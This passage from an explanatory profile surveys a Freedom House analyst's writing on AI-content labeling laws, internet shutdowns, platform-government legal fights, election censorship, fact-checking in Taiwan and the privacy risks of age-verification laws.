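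In February 2026, India's government required prominent labels on AI-generated content. Vesteinsson called labeling a positive step, and Freedom House had recommended it in 2023. But the same rules give social media platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove any content that the authorities flag. He warned that platforms would have little time to assess a complaint and would delete legitimate posts, including journalism and satire, to be safe. The deadline also gives platforms another reason to automate their decisions, as much longer deadlines in Vietnam and Nigeria had done in 2023.

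His other example is the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí, which made it a crime to use AI to imitate a person's image or voice without permission, or to intentionally spread AI-generated disinformation. The law exempts journalism, but in May 2026 the authorities used it to arrest and detain two online journalists, apparently for reporting on a video in which a local gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated.

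Vesteinsson doesn't establish whether the governor was right. But the liar's dividend becomes much more dangerous if a denial is enough to start a criminal case. The official in Tamil Nadu who called a recording fake could only hope that people believed him, while police in San Luis Potosí detained the people who had reported the story.

Vesteinsson also writes in the essay that people's rapid adoption of AI agents, services that carry out tasks independently, is already transforming the internet. He says societies should preserve open exchange and free expression as they adapt. This is the least developed part of his writing on AI. He gives no example of a government using agents to censor or spy, and he proposes no rules specifically for them.

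### What he wants governments and companies to do

The 2023 report has the most detailed proposals, which Freedom House published as its own policy recommendations. Freedom House wanted governments to require independent audits of AI systems and assessments of their effects on human rights. It said people should know when an automated system makes a decision about them, get an explanation, and be able to appeal to a human. It also said regulators would need enough money and expertise to enforce these requirements.

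In 2023, Freedom House asked the US Congress to pass a binding AI law based on human rights, and the Federal Election Commission to stop campaigns from using AI to misrepresent candidates. It also urged the European Union to ban facial recognition and predictive policing in its AI Act, which was still under negotiation. Vesteinsson helped present these recommendations, which were considerably stricter than his position in 2019, when he asked only for an outside audit of the New York police's pattern-finding software.

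Freedom House believes companies should label AI-generated content with a cryptographic signature and develop tools to detect it. They should also employ specialists who know the countries where they operate, and should not let software remove posts without meaningful human review.

Vesteinsson and Baker's 2026 article applies similar ideas to national AI projects. They want governments to assess a system's risks to human rights from design through use, and to let the people affected comment. A government should collect only the data a service needs and let that data be moved elsewhere. Companies that work for governments should investigate how their products might be abused, especially in countries that *Freedom on the Net* rates Not Free, and should put human rights ahead of a customer's wish for a localized product.

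These proposals are easier to apply in a democracy. A government that jails its critics is unlikely to publish an honest assessment of its own chatbot, so in the countries that worry Vesteinsson and Baker most, much would depend on foreign suppliers. In the article, they ask these suppliers to check their own projects but do not propose a law requiring it. In 2023 Vesteinsson and his co-authors warned that relying too heavily on companies to regulate themselves had left people's rights exposed.

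## What has he argued about shutdowns, platforms, elections and age checks?

Apart from AI, Vesteinsson writes mainly about governments that restrict the internet and about how companies and courts respond. He accepts some restrictions but wants them to be narrow, public and open to challenge. Several of his shorter articles have co-authors.

### Blocking and shutdowns

Nigeria blocked Twitter on June 5, 2021, and less than three weeks later Vesteinsson published an article about it in Just Security. Freedom House reprinted it without a byline as *Nigeria’s Twitter Ban Is a Bellwether Case for Internet Freedom* (2021), so he may have had a co-author.

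Twitter had just deleted a post by Nigeria's president, Muhammadu Buhari, and suspended his account for 12 hours. Buhari had warned "those misbehaving today" to remember the Biafran War of 1967–70, when a government blockade caused a famine that killed millions in a breakaway region. Someone who didn't know that history might not have recognized a threat. Vesteinsson praised Twitter for understanding the context.

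He suspected that the government had older grievances too. Nigerians had used Twitter in October 2020 to organize protests against police brutality and to share videos of soldiers firing on the protesters. In April 2021 the company had chosen Ghana over Nigeria for its African headquarters. He was inferring these motives, since the government had officially cited only unspecified "activities" that threatened the country.

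He argued that the ban mattered outside Nigeria because platforms were starting to enforce their rules against powerful politicians. He wanted them to continue, but expected more governments to retaliate with blocks or hostile laws, especially if Nigeria won concessions. He said democracies had a stake in the outcome, but proposed no specific action for them to take.

Nigerian groups had already gone to court. In July 2022 EFF (2022), a US digital rights group, reported that a West African regional court had ruled the ban unlawful and told Nigeria not to repeat it. The ban had lasted seven months and was over by then, so the ruling came too late for the people who had lost access, though it may deter another ban.

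After the 2022 protests in China against the zero-COVID policy, Vesteinsson made more practical proposals in *Chinese Protesters and the Global Internet Need One Another* (2023), which he wrote with Angeli Datt for The Diplomat. People in China had used VPNs to post videos on Twitter and Instagram, and Chinese people living abroad had spread them. Vesteinsson and Datt thought these foreign platforms were becoming more important because new rules were restricting online speech inside China. The rules required platforms there to display users' locations, register the real names of people who commented, and design their recommendation systems to promote "positive energy".

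They asked democracies to pay for easy-to-use tools that get around censorship and to help local groups distribute them. At the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, they also wanted governments to resist Chinese proposals that could break up the global internet.

Vesteinsson and Datt argued that companies needed enough staff to respond in a crisis. During the protests, automated accounts had flooded the relevant Twitter hashtags with pornography and escort advertisements. Twitter was slow to react, reportedly because of mass layoffs. The two acknowledged that no clear evidence linked the accounts to the Chinese government, although the tactic resembled earlier state campaigns.

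He and Grant Baker later wrote an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) about how censorship equipment spreads between countries. From the summer of 2024, WhatsApp messages in Pakistan often failed to arrive. Officials blamed undersea cables and VPNs, but researchers found that the authorities had installed equipment from a Chinese firm. The firm reportedly also had customers in Ethiopia, Kazakhstan and Myanmar.

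Vesteinsson and Baker also found examples of successful resistance. During protests in June 2024, Kenyans reported their country's first shutdown, which lasted about seven hours. Local groups sued, and a judge ordered telecom companies to keep people connected while the case continued. Russian dissidents started VPN Generator, which creates many small VPNs with a few hundred users each, so blocking one affects few people.

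The US aid cuts of 2025 also took money from people who build such tools. Vesteinsson and Baker want democracies, companies and civil society to find new ways to fund the work, but they don't say how much it would cost or who should pay for what.

Iran is the most extreme case in Vesteinsson's 2026 essay. In January the authorities cut off nearly all internet access for 20 days while killing thousands of people during a protest movement. They imposed another shutdown in February, when the United States and Israel attacked, and kept most of the population offline for about 88 days. In 2023 he told Hendrix about an even longer regional shutdown, which lasted 150 days in the Indian state of Manipur.

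At the October 2026 launch, he said shutdowns kept people from finding lifesaving medical information and checking on their families, according to Hendrix's transcript. In the essay, he focuses more on who could still get online. By May, Iranian companies were selling "Internet Pro" packages at five times the usual price to customers who agreed to surveillance. A complete shutdown also hurts officials and businesses, so a government has some reason to end it. If it can reconnect only the people it needs, it can keep everyone else offline for longer.

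Russia is moving in a similar direction. In September 2025 the authorities introduced a register of services that providers should keep running during shutdowns, including state media and the state-owned messenger Max. During restrictions in May 2026, people reported that even listed websites were unavailable. That March, the authorities had reportedly told providers to deny access to people using VPNs. These measures strengthen Vesteinsson's case for funding anticensorship tools, but they make the tools harder to build and use.

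### Governments and social media companies

Twitter sued the Indian government in July 2022 after receiving orders to take down hundreds of accounts. Vesteinsson wrote an op-ed about the case in the *Los Angeles Times*, which has a page on Freedom House's website titled *What Twitter’s lawsuit against the Indian government could mean*. The Wire, an Indian news site, said an op-ed in that newspaper, probably his, argued that a victory for Twitter would help other free-expression suits against the government.

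His employer, Freedom House (2022), sided with Twitter in its own statement. It called the suit an example of how companies should respond to censorship and said the outcome would have global repercussions.

Twitter lost its lawsuit against the Indian government. The judge wrote that the company had not explained its delay in complying, according to The Daily Beast's *Judge Chucks Twitter’s Censorship Lawsuit Against Indian Government*. In September 2025, the same court dismissed a challenge by the company, by then called X, to the government's takedown orders and to the online portal for issuing them, as Gupta (2025) reports in *How X’s Failed Legal Challenge Reshapes Free Speech in India*.

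Vesteinsson told Hendrix in 2023, between the two defeats, that companies should expect more takedown requests before India's next election and should push back as far as Indian law allowed. The two rulings may leave companies little legal room to do so.

In the same interview, he objected to laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. The Texas law, for example, barred platforms from removing or demoting a post because of its viewpoint. Vesteinsson agreed with the laws' supporters that platforms have "too much power, full stop" over what people can say. But he thought the laws would stop companies from enforcing their own rules against hateful and false content.

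He preferred laws that make platforms more transparent, give researchers access to data, and limit the personal data that recommendation systems can collect and use. He didn't feel able to say how the Supreme Court should decide the cases.

In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, decided on July 1, 2024, the US Supreme Court set aside two appeals court decisions, one against Florida's law and one in favor of Texas's, and sent the cases back. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, had challenged the laws as a whole. The lower courts had focused on services such as Facebook's News Feed and had not worked out what else the laws covered, so the justices did not decide whether either law could stand.

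The majority held that, under the First Amendment, choosing and ranking posts in the main feeds is a form of expression, and that a state cannot interfere with it just to correct the balance of viewpoints. Texas was therefore unlikely to succeed in enforcing its law against how platforms moderate those feeds.

This supports Vesteinsson's conclusion, but the Court was protecting the companies' own speech, while he wanted platforms to be able to reduce harmful content. Companies could make the same free-speech argument against some of the transparency laws he prefers. Florida and Texas also required platforms to give users reasons for removing their posts, and one appeals court thought explaining millions of decisions a day would be too burdensome. The Supreme Court left that question to the lower courts.

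### Elections

In *The Struggle for Trust Online*, Funk, Vesteinsson and Baker (2024) argue that many governments want the legitimacy of an election without the risk of losing it. During the report's coverage period, 41 of the 72 countries it assessed held or prepared for national elections. In 25 of the 41, governments blocked websites, restricted social media or cut off the internet. In at least 21 of them, progovernment commentators manipulated online information.

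Shutdowns were the least common form of election censorship, perhaps because they are unpopular. Blocking websites was the most common, since a government can remove unwelcome reporting while leaving its own messages online. Venezuela's government blocked sites that told voters where to vote in an opposition primary.

In Pakistan, Imran Khan's party used an AI avatar to deliver speeches he had written in prison. Users reported trouble getting online during the party's virtual rallies. On election day the authorities restricted mobile connections, and some voters said this made it harder to find their polling stations. These cases show how censorship can obstruct voting directly, but the counts of countries don't measure how many votes it changed.

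The same three authors defended fact-checkers in *Delegitimizing the Messenger*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published before the 2024 US election. American researchers who had identified false claims during the 2020 campaign were facing lawsuits, congressional subpoenas and online abuse. In South Korea, a university-linked project called SNUFactCheck reportedly lost a major sponsor because of attacks by the ruling party, and it later suspended its work. Some governments and their supporters also imitate fact-checkers. In Russia, a progovernment channel called War on Fakes presents false Kremlin claims as verified.

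Funk, Vesteinsson and Baker want laws that give vetted researchers access to platform data, and more funding for their work. Meta had replaced a tool for following posts in real time with a more limited one, and X had put important data behind an expensive paywall. The three don't discuss how the public can tell whether a complaint about a fact-checker is fair or cynical.

Vesteinsson came closer to addressing that problem in his chapter on Taiwan in *Adaptation and Innovation* (Linzer, Zommer and Vesteinsson, 2025), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit. A Taiwanese fact-checker told him that critics called their organization biased for correcting more rumors about the ruling Democratic Progressive Party than about other parties. The fact-checker said there were more rumors about that party.

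One possible answer is to let people see fact-checking and take part in it. On Cofacts, a Taiwanese platform, anyone can submit a doubtful message, write a correction or endorse someone else's. Users can also forward messages to its chatbot on LINE, the country's most popular messaging app. Similar chatbots can check forwarded messages without weakening the encryption of the original conversation, which was also important to Vesteinsson in his 2019 writing. He thinks the open model may reduce accusations of bias but doesn't protect fact-checkers from harassment.

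Before Taiwan's January 2024 election, influence campaigns linked to China spread rumors about poisoned imported eggs and about scandals involving President Tsai Ing-wen. AI-generated news presenters promoted an e-book of smears against her. But researchers found that AI was usually one part of a more conventional campaign. Many campaigns promoted longer-term themes, such as distrust of the United States, and Vesteinsson thought these campaigns might have had less effect on whether people voted.

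Vesteinsson praised Taiwan's 2023 legal changes. Political advertisements must name their funders, and candidates can report misleading AI-generated content about themselves to the police. If police technologists confirm that AI produced it, the candidate can ask platforms to remove it within two days. He preferred this to Taiwan's earlier approach, in which the authorities fined or briefly detained many people over false or misleading comments about COVID-19.

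He suggests that other governments could learn from Taiwan by working with volunteer programmers and ensuring that civil society groups have enough money. But he says some of Taiwan's success may be hard to copy because it has a small, closely connected group of organizations and a strong tradition of volunteer programming. The chapter relies heavily on interviews and a workshop with people who do this work, and he doesn't present a test of how much the work changed what voters believed.

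Freedom House lists a 2023 keynote by Vesteinsson to the Cambodia Commission of Inquiry on Cambodia's national election, a 2024 panel at the Reagan Institute on foreign influence in American elections, and a keynote and panel on internet freedom at the 2024 Tallinn Digital Summit. It doesn't include what he said at any of the three events. An event page from Freedom House (2024) lists him and Funk as presenting the findings of *The Struggle for Trust Online* in October 2024.

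### Age checks

By June 2026, policymakers in 10 of the 38 countries in *Freedom on the Net* had proposed, passed or implemented age-assurance laws for social media or other nonpornographic content. Vesteinsson argues that companies can't yet do these checks on a large scale without risking people's privacy and security. At the 2026 launch, he said that every method ready for the market either processes sensitive information or depends on earlier mass data collection.

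| Method | What a company uses | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Age inference | Past activity, the age of an account, or data from brokers and other companies | Someone must already have collected the data |
| Face analysis | A photo of the user's face | It often mistakes older teenagers for adults and young adults for minors |
| ID check | A government document, often with a photo of the user's face | A leak can expose identity documents |

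Adults have to pass age checks too, since a platform can't identify children without checking everyone. Many platforms also hire another company to run the checks, which adds another place where data can leak. Vesteinsson's example is Discord, a chat platform that in October 2025 disclosed a breach at a contractor. Attackers may have obtained 70,000 photos of IDs that users had sent to appeal decisions about their age.

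Supporters of age limits want to protect children's safety and mental health. Indonesia's rules, for instance, treat contact with strangers and pornographic content as high risks. Users can easily evade a limit that relies on them to state their own age, so supporters can reasonably argue that it needs some kind of check. Vesteinsson accepts that protecting children is an important aim.

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, the first of its kind, took effect in December 2025. By March 2026 platforms had deleted about 5 million accounts, according to the country's online safety regulator. But in one early survey, 85 percent of children under 16 said they still used social media. In another, more than 60 percent of 14- and 15-year-olds said they did, and 57 percent of those users, or about a third of everyone surveyed, said they had manipulated the age checks.

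These results suggest that the ban is easy to get around, but they don't show whether it has made children safer. Some children may use social media less or have started later than they would have without the ban. The surveys also can't show what adults lose because of the checks.

Australia's law partly addresses the privacy concern. It requires platforms to protect privacy and collect only necessary data, and the regulator accepts a range of age-check methods. In the first survey, about a fifth of the children had submitted a photo of their face and a tenth had used a government ID, so most had apparently done neither.

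Age checks could reveal less if an organization that already knows a person's age issued a digital token confirming only that they are over 16. The platform would then never see their name or ID. Somebody would still have to hold the original information, which fits Vesteinsson's description, but a leak at the platform would do much less damage. He says age assurance needs more technical research, so his objection is to using current methods at this scale.

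Vesteinsson considers Turkey's proposal much more dangerous. In April 2026 its parliament passed a bill to keep children under 15 off social media, though it did not have final approval by the end of May. Platforms would have to check ages through e-Devlet, a government-run identity system, which would in effect tie every account to a real name. Turkish authorities already arrest people for criticizing President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan online. Vesteinsson's fear that the government would use this information against its critics is still a prediction, but the government would have the means to do so and has used similar information that way before.

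By June 2026, 19 US states had passed age limits for social media, but lawsuits had paused most of them. Courts generally found that the laws probably violated the First Amendment because they treated some kinds of online content differently from others. In June 2025, however, the Supreme Court had upheld a Texas law that required age checks for pornographic websites.

Utah went further in March 2026 and required such websites to look for local visitors who used VPNs to avoid its age checks. Vesteinsson warns that websites may start to treat all encrypted traffic as suspicious. A system that detects VPN users could serve the purposes of either Utah or Russia, though he does not equate the two governments.

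He called the rapid spread of these laws "the most significant live experiment in internet regulation in years." At the launch, his colleague Jennifer Brody presented Freedom House's alternative, which is to make platforms safer by design and stop recommendation systems from pushing harmful content at children. That would avoid identity checks only if the safer design applied to everyone, because platforms that had to treat children differently from adults would need some way to tell them apart.
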